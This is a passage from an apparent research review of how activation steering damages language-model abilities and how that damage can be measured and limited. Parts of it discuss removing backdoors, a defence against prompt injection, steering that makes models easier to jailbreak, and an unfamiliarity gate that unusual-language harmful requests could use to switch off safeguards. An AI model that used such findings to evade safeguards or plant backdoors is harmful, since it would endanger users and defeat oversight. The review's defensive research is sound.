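In the compression experiments, models kept the ability to choose an answer longer than the ability to write one in a set format. Some steering experiments suggest a similar pattern. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. *Ghost Hunt*, their November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

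Attempts to remove the backdoors mostly failed. A direction built from six general questions about hidden behaviour, which Anthropic had used to detect such models, worked no better than random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a real user would not know the trigger. Li and colleagues' method for image classifiers avoids this problem by estimating the trigger first.

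Goyal and Daumé's results include a similar split. After one trained method steered Qwen-2.5-7B towards trusting documents, MMLU accuracy went from 62% to 63% and GSM8k accuracy from 19% to 16%, but the perplexity of the model's own written answers rose from 3.8 to 14.8. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) reports the same pattern in another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where MMLU accuracy stayed flat up to a steering strength of 2 while perplexity rose by 30%. At a strength of 8, perplexity was up by 395% and MMLU accuracy had fallen to 31.8%.

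A 30% rise in perplexity adds 0.26 nats to the average loss per token, about five times as much as Linear-AcT added on Llama3-8B. In this case, anyone who checked perplexity as well as MMLU, the other standard metric, would have noticed a problem.

Multiple-choice tests can also mislead researchers about whether steering worked. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested published Contrastive Activation Addition vectors on two models, using both two-option questions and written answers graded by three language models. The refusal vector greatly raised scores on the two-option questions but did not increase refusals in the written answers. The vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, did the reverse. Only the hallucination vector had the intended effect on both. The graders' scores had a correlation of 0.93 with human scores on a sample of 180 answers, so noisy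 grading is an unlikely explanation for these differences.

MMLU can also be the more sensitive test. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, a misplaced honesty threshold lowered Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score by 16 points. Results on two tests of written answers also got worse, but MMLU was the most sensitive of the three. Which test format shows a decline first under steering probably depends on the direction of the vector.

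### Hedging and refusal

A steered model can also keep an ability but use it less. It might answer "it depends" where it used to give a definite answer, or refuse requests it used to accept. MMLU cannot detect this because it has no option to abstain.

*Beyond Bias Scores* shows how such a change can look like an improvement. Some bias tests ask an ambiguous question about two people and let the model answer that it cannot tell. Suppose a model picks one of the two people in 60 questions out of 100, choosing the stereotyped person 40 times and the other 20 times, a surplus of 20. Steering then makes it pick a person in only 30 questions, with the same two-to-one preference. The surplus falls to 10, so a score based on it halves even though the preference has not changed.

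*Beyond Bias Scores* found that most of the apparent gain in its main test case, a Qwen2.5-7B model steered at layer 18, came from a change in how often the model answered. This effect depends on the test allowing abstention, and it nearly disappeared on StereoSet, where the third option is an unrelated word. The paper calls the Qwen case a stress test, and it is not typical. Across 99 configurations, the change in answer rate accounted for a median of 4% of the total change in the score, and for more than half of it in only 17% of configurations. The evidence therefore supports the claim that steering sometimes changes how readily a model commits to an answer and that a single score can hide this, but it does not show that steering usually causes hedging.

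*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* also studied steering against social bias. Steering reduced stereotyped answers, as intended, in models with only basic training, but in fine-tuned models it mainly reduced unrelated answers. The aggregate score did not show this difference.

Goyal and Daumé also studied refusals. Chat models often refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Difference-in-means steering raised Llama-3.2-3B's answer rate on such requests by 32 percentage points. MMLU and GSM8k scores mostly held, as did refusals of openly harmful requests. However, all five steering methods made all four models easier to manipulate with adversarial prompts.

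Goyal and Daumé's calibration set included harmful requests paired with refusals, but this did not prevent the weakness, and leaving those examples out gave similar results. Their explanation is that the activations for disguised harmful requests lie close to those for harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests affects both. The harmful requests in the calibration set were plainly worded, and their activations lay elsewhere. The weakness is a change in the model's willingness to answer, but the same mechanism could also damage an ability. If the calibration set covers only the ordinary form of a task, it may not protect the model's ability to do an unusual form.

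*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found large changes in refusal while MMLU scores barely changed. The intervention resembles statistic matching less than the others do, because it acts during fine-tuning. Training data that encourages a bad habit, such as making things up, normally changes the weights to produce that habit. Preventative steering adds a vector for the habit to the activations during training, so the weights don't need to change as much to produce it, and removes the vector afterwards.

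The team tested steering vectors for hallucination and sycophancy on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Within any one series of steering strengths, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points and the answers stayed coherent. Between no steering and the highest strength, hallucination steering reduced the success of harmful requests on one benchmark by 39 to 85 points, far more than it changed hallucination itself. This side effect was mostly welcome, but it may partly reflect the restoration of refusals that fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened. Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, and on every model at least two safety benchmarks moved in opposite directions.

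Tang and colleagues also subtracted the same vectors while the original models ran, which is closer to statistic matching. Coherence stayed above 89% except when they subtracted the hallucination vector from Llama-3.1-8B at the highest strength, which reduced it to 40%. They did not measure MMLU with this method, and each result in the study comes from a single run.

Comparing multiple-choice and written answers is not enough to tell whether a model has lost the ability to answer or the willingness to. A model that still picks the right option but no longer writes the right answer may be hedging, refusing or producing broken text. Separating these cases requires reading the answers or using a grader that distinguishes them.

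### Better logic and weaker facts

In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models from judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. For example, the argument "Everything with fins lives in the desert, and dolphins have fins, so dolphins live in the desert" is valid, but models often call it invalid because its conclusion is false.

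The researchers recorded a model's activations on arguments with the words replaced by letters, such as "All X need Y". For each layer they steered, they trained a small network to predict, from the activation on a normal argument, what the activation on its abstract version would be. During use, the method blends each token's activation with the prediction:

a' = (1 − α)a + αâ

Here a is the token's activation, â is the predicted abstract activation, and α rises from 0 at the start of the argument to a chosen maximum at the end. Like statistic matching, this pulls activations towards a reference, but the reference differs for each input.

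The same â applies to every token of an argument, so the difference between the activations of two tokens with the same α shrinks to (1 − α) times its original size. At α = 0.5, the difference at that layer is halved. Steering that only adds a constant vector does not change these differences.

On arguments in English, the method raised the average score across six models from 58.1 to 97.0. The score is accuracy multiplied by one minus the gap between arguments where logic and common sense agree and those where they conflict. The small networks were trained only on English, and the gain was smaller in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, from 52.0 to 68.4.

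The best maximum strengths were between about 0.4 and 0.6. At those settings, perplexity on ordinary web text rose by at most 5%, with similar increases in every language tested. It rose by more than 10% only at strengths of 0.8 and above. The researchers also ran a multilingual version of MMLU and, unusually, split the results by kind of subject. Accuracy fell more in factual subjects, such as geography, biology and world history, than in abstract algebra and formal logic.

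This pattern would be expected if a narrow kind of ability declined while perplexity stayed steady, but the evidence does not prove it. The main text shows the losses only as curves averaged over models and languages, and it gives no figure for factual subjects at the working strengths. The evidence supports the claim that factual ability declines more than logical ability as the strength rises, but not the claim that factual ability collapses while perplexity stays within 5%. The team had also predicted the direction of the effect, since the method is meant to suppress the model's knowledge of the world. They suggest switching it off for tasks that need facts.

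### Interventions with small measured costs

Other studies found little damage. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) defends language-model agents that read web pages or files in which an attacker may have hidden instructions. The method subtracts one vector from the activations of every token from these sources. Like DiffMean, it applies a constant shift, but it doesn't apply it to the user's own words.

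In tests on five open models with 8 to 106 billion parameters, attackers took control in 10% to 49% of episodes without the defense and 0.6% to 7.9% with it. The defended models kept 93% to 100% of their usefulness on harmless tasks. Performance fell more on some tasks that required the model to reason over the steered text itself, which depend most on the altered activations. The usefulness score also doesn't count differences in typography, which is reasonable for most purposes but could hide a problem for a user who needs text copied exactly.

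*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) measured the MMLU and TriviaQA accuracy of six models across a range of steered behaviours and steering strengths. The table gives each model's scores without steering and the largest change, up or down, that any setting caused.

| Model | MMLU before | Largest MMLU change | TriviaQA before | Largest TriviaQA change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
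| 1 | 66.6% | 0.5 points | 37.5% | 0.0 points |
| 2 | 22.0% | 0.0 points | 33.7% | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 59.6% | 8.5 points | 47.0% | 3.7 points |
| 4 | 46.1% | 12.3 points | 18.0% | 0.0 points |
| 5 | 78.2% | 3.2 points | 62.8% | 0.0 points |
| 6 | 82.7% | 1.5 points | 64.2% | 0.0 points |

The paper concludes that the changes are minimal and typically below 5%. They are below 5% in ten of the twelve cells. The other two are the MMLU scores of models 3 and 4, so a third of the models had a setting that changed MMLU by more than eight points. Model 2 scored below the 25% expected from guessing before any steering, so its steady MMLU score is not evidence that steering preserved its knowledge. The two tests can also give very different results for the same model. Model 4's MMLU score changed by 12.3 points, while its TriviaQA score did not change.

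Even with these exceptions, the results suggest that steering does not usually do broad damage. In four of the six models, no setting tested changed either score by more than 3.2 points. Lu and colleagues likewise found no loss on four benchmarks after activation capping.

### Why side effects are hard to foresee

If designers could predict side effects from the steering vector, they would know which abilities to test. The simplest theory treats the model as roughly linear for small changes:

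change in ability ≈ α(g·v)

Here v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and g is the direction in activation space that raises the score on some ability fastest. According to this formula, doubling the strength doubles the side effect, reversing the vector reverses the side effect, and a vector perpendicular to g has no side effect.

In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues found that weak steering towards certain concepts slightly raised the 2B model's MMLU score. When they reversed the direction, the gains disappeared or turned into losses. If any small disturbance could produce these gains, the reversed direction would presumably have produced them too, so they seem to depend on what the vector represents.

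The linear formula leaves out terms that matter for larger changes. Suppose steering with strength α changes a model's accuracy by 2α − α² points. Accuracy rises by one point at α = 1, is unchanged at α = 2, and falls by eight points at α = 4. At α = −1, it falls by three. A designer who tested only α = 1 would expect further gains from stronger steering.

The linear term can also miss changes in a bias score. *Beyond Bias Scores* computed the direction that would change the model's preference between stereotyped and other answers, and found that the usual steering vector was nearly perpendicular to it. The formula would therefore predict almost no effect on the bias score, but in the test case the score did change, mostly because the model changed how often it answered.

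*SteeringSafety*, a benchmark presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, measured how five steering methods affect the area of safety they target and eight others. It found substantial spillover into the other areas but no clear pattern, because the results depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour. An earlier version of *SteeringSafety* tested methods including difference in means on 17 datasets and three models. Most of the nine areas concern conduct, such as bias and harmfulness, rather than ability, but reasoning is included.

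*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a more basic reason for doubt. The hypothesis holds that a model represents a concept as a direction, that a longer vector means more of the concept, and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending only on the vector's strength. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task but, when added, steer towards an unrelated third task.

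Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so they prove that such effects are possible but don't show how common they are. A vector computed as an ordinary difference in means may behave more simply, though Hewitt disputes that such vectors are any more natural than trained ones. He accepts that some directions may work linearly. He advises expecting that a network may respond to any intervention in complicated ways, and relying on strong evaluations.

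The point about strength applies to methods that correct some inputs more than others. The activation cap in the earlier example, with a threshold of 5, adds 2 units to an input at 3 but would add 7 to one at −2. If the later layers respond differently to 2 units and to 7, a test on inputs that need small corrections does not reliably show what happens to inputs that need large ones. The inputs furthest from the reference get the largest corrections, and they are also the most likely to be missing from the calibration set.

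## How can the damage be found and reduced?

Finding a narrow loss takes a deliberate search, because a standard exam can miss even a large loss elsewhere. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* reports an experiment that added one vector to the activations of Qwen2.5-32B to weaken its refusals. On two of the five shortened benchmarks used, the model's MMLU score went from 77.1 to 77.4, while its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 77.5 to 59.7.

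### Designing a test for narrow losses

The test compares one model with and without the intervention on the same questions. Testing ten skills in three languages, with both multiple-choice and written answers, gives 60 combinations. The skills should include some that are rare in the calibration set, some that fragility profiles or forecasts of side effects mark as vulnerable, and some that the intervention seems likely to suppress, such as role-play when the intervention is an activation cap. Some written answers should run to hundreds of tokens so that errors can build up. Graders should record wrong answers, refusals and broken formats separately.

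Researchers should run the unaltered model twice on every prompt, because some answers change between runs without any intervention. They should also test the model with a control intervention. For each token, they measure the length of the change that the safety method makes, then apply a change of the same length in a random direction. If the random change also ruins the model's JSON output, that skill is fragile under any disturbance of this size. If only the safety method ruins it, the direction of that method's change probably matters. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the random vectors should have the same covariance as the activations, and researchers should try several in case one is unusual.

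Researchers should also vary the mix of inputs. If a method recomputes its statistics from each batch, they can change each skill's share of the batch and include batches with only one skill. If the statistics are fixed, they have to change the calibration set instead. For example, they could build the correction three times, using calibration sets with 0%, 1% and 20% Welsh text. If the model's Welsh improves as the share rises, a gap in the calibration set explains at least part of the loss.

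A weak intervention can look safe only because it does very little. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) therefore compared steering methods at strengths that left equal amounts of toxicity, as well as at equal strength. A method should also be tested on different prompts from those used to choose its settings. The study used the same 3,000 prompts for both, which Makarov lists as a limitation.

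### How many questions the test needs

The number of questions for a paired test depends on two shares. Let ψ be the share of questions on which the two versions differ in correctness, and δ the net drop in accuracy. The standard formula is:

n = (z_α√ψ + z_β√(ψ − δ²))²/δ²

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.96. For 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, z_β is 0.84. Suppose 10% of answers change and accuracy drops by 5 points, so 7.5% go from right to wrong and 2.5% from wrong to right. Then:

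n = (1.96 × 0.316 + 0.84 × 0.312)²/0.0025 ≈ 310

Testing 60 skills at the 5% level each would produce about three false alarms even if the intervention did no harm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 60, which raises z_α to 3.34 and n to about 700.

| Net drop | Answers that change | Questions for one skill | Questions for each of 60 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 35% | 30 | 65 |
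| 5 points | 10% | 310 | 700 |
| 5 points | 20% | 630 | 1,400 |
| 2 points | 10% | 1,960 | 4,370 |

At 700 questions per skill, the whole test has 42,000 questions, about three times as many as MMLU.

Controlling the false-discovery rate can make the test shorter. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the skills it flags, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm among all 60 skills. The procedure sorts the 60 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one, at position k, that is no larger than 0.05k/60, and flags the first k skills. If ten skills are damaged, the tenth p-value has to be below 0.0083 instead of Bonferroni's 0.00083, and roughly 480 questions per skill are enough. If only one skill is damaged, the procedure saves almost no questions. It suits a first screening, after which the researcher retests the flagged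 skills on new questions.

To show that a skill survived, and not just that no drop was found, a researcher sets a margin in advance and checks whether the whole confidence interval for the change in score lies inside it. Makarov used this kind of equivalence test for toxicity and perplexity. If 10% of answers change and the two versions of the model score the same, the 90% interval is about ±2 points with 700 questions and ±5 points with 100. Identical scores on a 100-question subject therefore do not rule out a five-point loss.

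### Monitoring a model in use

Testing before release cannot cover every later change in the inputs, and users' requests do not come with correct answers. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents an alarm for adapted image classifiers that needs no labels for the new images, but does need a labelled set from the original data (1,000 images in most experiments).

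The alarm tracks the error rate averaged over the whole stream so far. It goes off when:

L > U + ε

L is a lower bound on that running error rate, U is an upper bound on the original network's error rate on the original data, and ε is the extra error the operator will tolerate, usually five points. Both bounds allow for sampling error, and L stays valid no matter how often the operator checks it.

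Without labels, L has to come from the network's uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability of its top class. An answer counts as uncertain if this exceeds a threshold. The error rate then equals the share of uncertain answers, minus those that are uncertain but right, plus those that are confident but wrong. The last two shares are unknown for new images. Schirmer and colleagues assume that, on average over the stream, uncertain but right answers are no more common than they were on the original data plus the share of new answers that are confident but wrong. It follows that:

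error rate ≥ share uncertain now − share uncertain but right on the original data

Suppose the original network was wrong on 10% of the labelled images and uncertain but right on another 4%. If it is now uncertain about 30% of images, its error rate is at least 26% (30% minus 4%). With a tolerance of five percentage points, the limit is 15%, so the alarm goes off once there are enough images to rule out chance.

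If the assumption holds and the images are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the operator chooses, which was 20% in the experiments. The method does not guarantee that the alarm will catch a real decline. If the network becomes confident and wrong, the share of uncertain answers falls and so does the bound. TENT trains the network to be confident, so the method chooses a new threshold after each update by running the adapted network on the labelled images again.

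The alarm worked well in most tests. It stayed silent on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on satellite photographs where the error rate rose but remained within the tolerance. On heavily corrupted ImageNet pictures, it went off within 25 steps for all four adaptation methods. It also went off when TENT had made a network give every picture the same label. With only 100 labelled images, detection was at most slightly slower.

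For methods that adapt only the final layer, uncertainty was unreliable and the alarm missed severe shifts. Distance to the nearest class centre worked better. Operators cannot check the central assumption without labels, but in the experiments it held in almost all cases for adapted networks.

The running average is the main weakness when the lost capability is narrow. A network could stop recognising a class that makes up 1% of the images without exceeding a five-point tolerance. A long period of low error also delays the alarm. If the error rate is 10% for 900 batches and then jumps to 50%, the running average takes another 129 batches to pass 15%.

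A separate alarm for each group would help where the group is easy to identify, such as a language. But if 60 alarms share a 20% limit on false alarms, each is allowed only 0.33%, and a rare group provides little data, so its alarm would be slow. The method also needs a fixed list of classes, which written answers don't have. The operator of a steered language model could instead run a sample of requests through the unaltered model and compare the answers. If the correction is fixed, the operator could also record its average size for each language and topic, then test any group whose corrections are unusually large.

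When an alarm goes off, the operator of an adapted classifier can restore its original weights, which is better timed than resetting them periodically. A fixed correction has no earlier state to restore, so reducing its damage requires changing how it works.

### Steering only when a detector fires

Much of the damage to neutral text comes from corrections it never needed. Conditional steering uses a detector to decide when to intervene, much as BNA looks for a backdoor before it corrects anything. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a detector to existing steering methods. Their method, DSAS, blends each token's original activation with the steered one:

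x' = (1 − h)x + h·T(x)

T(x) is the steered activation, and h, between 0 and 1, is a linear classifier's estimate of how much the token resembles toxic text. Each layer has its own classifier, trained on 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless "control" sentences.

The table compares toxicity and MMLU accuracy on three models. CAST is an earlier conditional method that makes a yes-or-no decision. For every method, the team chose the setting with the least toxicity among those that raised Wikipedia perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU by at most 3%.

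| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B: toxicity, MMLU | Gemma 2 2B: toxicity, MMLU | Qwen 2.5 7B: toxicity, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5%, 60.8% | 18.5%, 53.1% | 29.4%, 74.2% |
| CAST | 11.5%, 59.1% | 14.1%, 53.1% | 11.1%, 74.3% |
| CAA | 13.7%, 60.0% | 4.5%, 51.8% | 14.2%, 73.1% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6%, 59.8% | 3.5%, 51.8% | 9.8%, 73.0% |
| LinEAS | 9.8%, 59.2% | 6.5%, 52.0% | 15.6%, 73.6% |
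| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0%, 59.5% | 2.3%, 51.6% | 12.8%, 73.8% |

DSAS reduced toxicity further, with about the same drop in MMLU score. The MMLU scores are close partly because the selection rule required it. But when the team varied the steering strength over a wide range, steering with DSAS kept more accuracy than steering without it at any given level of toxicity.

The new risk is detector error, which averages can also hide. A detector that wrongly fires on 1% of harmless requests could be firing on every request in a category that makes up 1% of traffic. If a classifier is trained on only 64 sentences, with no chess notation and probably no Swahili among them, its output on such text is largely accidental. If the detector can't separate toxic from harmless text at all, DSAS behaves like ordinary steering and the original problem returns.

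Detector errors are at least easy to measure. A yes-or-no detector that never fires leaves the model's output unchanged, so a researcher can check whether a skill is affected by counting how often the detector fires on requests that use it, without grading any answers. If it never fires on 300 typical requests and their answers, it probably fires on fewer than 1% of such requests. This method does not work for DSAS because its h is never exactly zero.

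### Leaving unfamiliar inputs alone

Another kind of detector asks whether the calibration set contains anything like the current input. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, build such a gate into their steering method, COBRAS. It scores how close the prompt's activation lies to the calibration examples, then compares the result with scores for a reference set of ordinary prompts. The gate multiplies the steering strength by:

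g = min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p))

Here r is the share of reference prompts that lie closer to the calibration examples than the current prompt does, and p is a chosen threshold. With p = 0.9, a prompt at r = 0.8 gets full steering and one at r = 0.95 gets half. A prompt further from the calibration examples than every reference prompt gets none.

Dalili and colleagues fitted several steering methods to TruthfulQA, then tested the steered models on MMLU and GSM8K. Several methods without a gate lost accuracy on one or both tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, they then added a simpler gate, based on the distance to the nearest calibration examples, to four methods, including COBRAS. With this gate, accuracy on both tests stayed close to the unsteered model's, but a combined score for truthful and informative answers fell by 1.8 to 4.5 points. COBRAS raised that score from 43.0% to 68.1% without the added gate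 and to 63.6% with it.

This is direct evidence that leaving unfamiliar inputs uncorrected protects abilities missing from the calibration set, at least as measured by whole-benchmark scores. The gate addresses the problem of rare groups because it does not correct inputs that the statistics do not describe.

A harmful request in an unusual style or language may also look unfamiliar, and the gate would then switch the safety method off. For a Swahili speaker, an English-based gate might preserve the model's fluency but remove its safeguards. Dalili and colleagues tested helpfulness, truthfulness and toxicity, but not deliberate attempts to evade the gate. COBRAS also sets the gate only once, at the end of the prompt, so the gate cannot adjust if the answer later drifts. The full method slowed text generation by 32%. Using a quarter of the calibration examples and fewer steps cut the slowdown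 to 7% but lowered the combined score by 1.8 points.

### Limiting how far an activation can move

A gate decides whether to steer, but a correction can still be too large when it applies. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, therefore calculate a separate strength for every token. They choose the largest α that satisfies:

D(h + αv) ≤ ε

Here h is the activation and v is a difference in means. D is the distance from activations typical of the desired behaviour, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations. The limit ε is a distance that 95% of those activations fall within.

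In a channel whose typical values have mean 10 and standard deviation 2, the limit is about 14. If v is 4, an activation at 2 gets α = 3 and one at 12 gets α = 0.5, so both end at 14. The method prevents the correction from overshooting the normal range, but it pushes every input to the edge of that range, including inputs that needed no correction. With many channels the end points differ, but the rule still has no condition for leaving neutral text unchanged.

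Vogels and colleagues tested six models on three sets of tasks with written answers. A score of 1 means steering corrected every answer that lacked the desired behaviour. On Llama-3.1-8B, In-Distribution Steering averaged 0.64, compared with 0.33 and 0.36 for CAA at two fixed strengths. Its answers had a perplexity of 4.60, slightly above 4.13 and 4.48 for CAA. MERA, which also varies its strength by input but lacks In-Distribution Steering's limit, had a perplexity of 11.93 and sometimes produced broken text.

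Staying within the normal range does not guarantee that an ability survives. Vogels and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards correct answers on MMLU. In-Distribution Steering corrected a net 16% to 18% of the wrong answers on four models, but it reduced the number of correct answers by 49% on Qwen-2.5-7B and by 28% on Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The fixed CAA vectors changed both Qwen models' results much less.

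Part of the reason may be that the method measures distance in only a few directions, which together account for 40% of the variance in the calibration activations. It ignores the other directions because estimates in many dimensions need far more examples. An activation can therefore look normal by this measure but still be unusual in a direction that some skill depends on.

### Separate corrections for classes and clusters

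When different inputs need different corrections, a single population mean is the wrong reference. CAFA, the image method described earlier, replaces it with one reference per class. Its loss function is:

loss = average of ln(D_predicted/Σ D_c)

D_c is the squared distance from a picture's final-layer activations to the training images of class c, adjusted for their covariance. D_predicted is that distance for the class the network predicts. Lowering the loss moves the picture closer to its predicted class relative to the others.

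Jung and colleagues compared CAFA with training the network to match one overall mean and covariance. The table gives error rates. Office-Home contains photographs, artwork and clip art of everyday objects.

| Test | No adaptation | Batch statistics recomputed | Overall mean and covariance | CAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 29.1% | 15.6% | 19.1% | 12.1% |
| Corrupted ImageNet | 82.0% | 68.5% | 72.4% | 55.2% |
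| Office-Home | 53.8% | 52.7% | 55.4% | 48.3% |

On all three, training the network to match the overall statistics did worse than recomputing the batch statistics, while matching by class did best. CAFA was also more accurate than TENT under label shift. When each batch of corrupted CIFAR-10 images contained only one class, and both methods mixed in training statistics, the error rate was 17.6% for CAFA and 26.0% for TENT.

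CAFA relies on the network's own predictions, so a misclassified picture moves towards the wrong class. Jung and colleagues note that this matters most before the network has adapted, when it makes more mistakes. Class statistics also don't describe differences within a class, which was the problem in Burns and Steinhardt's two-cluster example.

Language models have no fixed classes, so CHaRS finds groups by clustering. It divides the activations for undesired and desired text into clusters, then uses optimal transport to decide how much of each undesired cluster should move to each desired one. This gives every undesired cluster its own displacement D_i. A new activation x receives a weighted mixture:

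x' = x + α Σ w_i(x)D_i

The weights w_i are largest for the clusters nearest to x. The method does not match covariances within clusters, because estimates from so few examples would be too noisy.

Correcting each cluster separately can in principle help a rare group. On one channel, suppose 75% of toxic activations lie near 0 and 25% near 10, while the matching harmless clusters lie near 1 and 6. The common cluster should shift by +1 and the rare one by −4. A single difference in means would shift both by 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−4) = −0.25, which is wrong for both.

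Makarov proved in an October 2026 study that the displacements weighted by cluster size always add up to the ordinary difference in means, whichever pairing the transport step chooses. CHaRS can therefore differ from a single vector only when the weights w_i differ from the cluster sizes. They barely differ at the default settings of the published toxicity code, because the code forms four clusters from averages of whole texts and a typical token lies about equally far from all four.

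In all eight tests on Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, Makarov found CHaRS statistically equivalent to Mean-AcT, which adds only a difference in means. The equivalence margins were 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. The original paper's results for general ability are consistent with this. On seven chat models, adding the CHaRS correction and adding a single vector gave averages within one point of each other on the five short benchmarks, and both averages were well below those of the unsteered models.

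Makarov then built a version that treats tokens differently, using 32 clusters of individual tokens and weights that strongly favour the nearest clusters. At a high steering strength, it left 37% to 39% less toxicity than a single vector on Gemma and 51% to 61% less on Granite. At equal toxicity, its text also had lower perplexity, by 7% and 12.5%. But a nearly constant correction built from the same clusters also left about 30% less toxicity than the usual vector. Some of the gain may therefore come from a better single direction, and it is unclear from the study how much comes from treating tokens differently.

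When the pairing between clusters was too blurred, Gemma's answers collapsed into repeated fragments as the steering strength rose from 2 to 3. Their median perplexity still improved from 7.0 to 6.5, because a loop of short words is easy to predict. A simple count of repeated phrases revealed the problem.

More clusters also mean fewer examples in each. With 200 examples in 32 clusters, each has about six, and the typical error of a cluster's mean is 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the mean of all 200. Makarov had about 30,000 tokens on each side, enough to avoid this problem for common kinds of text, but a task with two examples still won't get its own cluster. He measured toxicity, fluency and repetition, so it is unknown whether a version that treats tokens differently protects rare abilities better than a single vector does.

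### Training the model to work under steering

The remaining approach changes the model so that steering does less harm. Stickland and colleagues proposed it in 2024 under the name KL-then-steer. They first train the model, with the steering vector in place, to give nearly the same next-token probabilities on ordinary requests as the original model without steering. They then use the trained model with the vector. The training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. One form is:

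KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the original model's probability for each possible token, and q is the steered model's. The divergence is zero if p and q are the same for every token.

Training the model with the vector applied lets the later layers adjust to the altered activations. However, this changes the weights, and a main attraction of statistic matching is that it leaves them alone. The training can itself cause forgetting, and it fits one vector at one strength, so changing either may require training again. The model could also learn to cancel the vector in general, including on the harmful requests the vector is meant to affect.

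Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested a related idea that leaves the model's weights alone. They trained the detector and the steering map together, with a penalty on any change to the activations of the 32 control sentences:

loss = (distance from steered toxic text to harmless text) + γ(change in control text)

Compared with plain LinEAS, one version of this training cut toxicity from 9.8% to 5.2% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 6.5% to 1.6% on Gemma 2 2B and from 15.6% to 12.9% on Qwen 2.5 7B. MMLU accuracy was 0.1 to 0.8 points higher on all three models. Protecting ordinary text during training therefore does not have to weaken the safety effect, though these results give little evidence of how well it works when the model's own weights change.

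Both approaches protect only what their ordinary examples contain, and both minimise an average over those examples. A large change on a rare kind of text barely affects that average, so training gets only a weak signal to correct it. Giving rare skills a larger share of the examples would strengthen the signal, but only for skills that someone thought to include.
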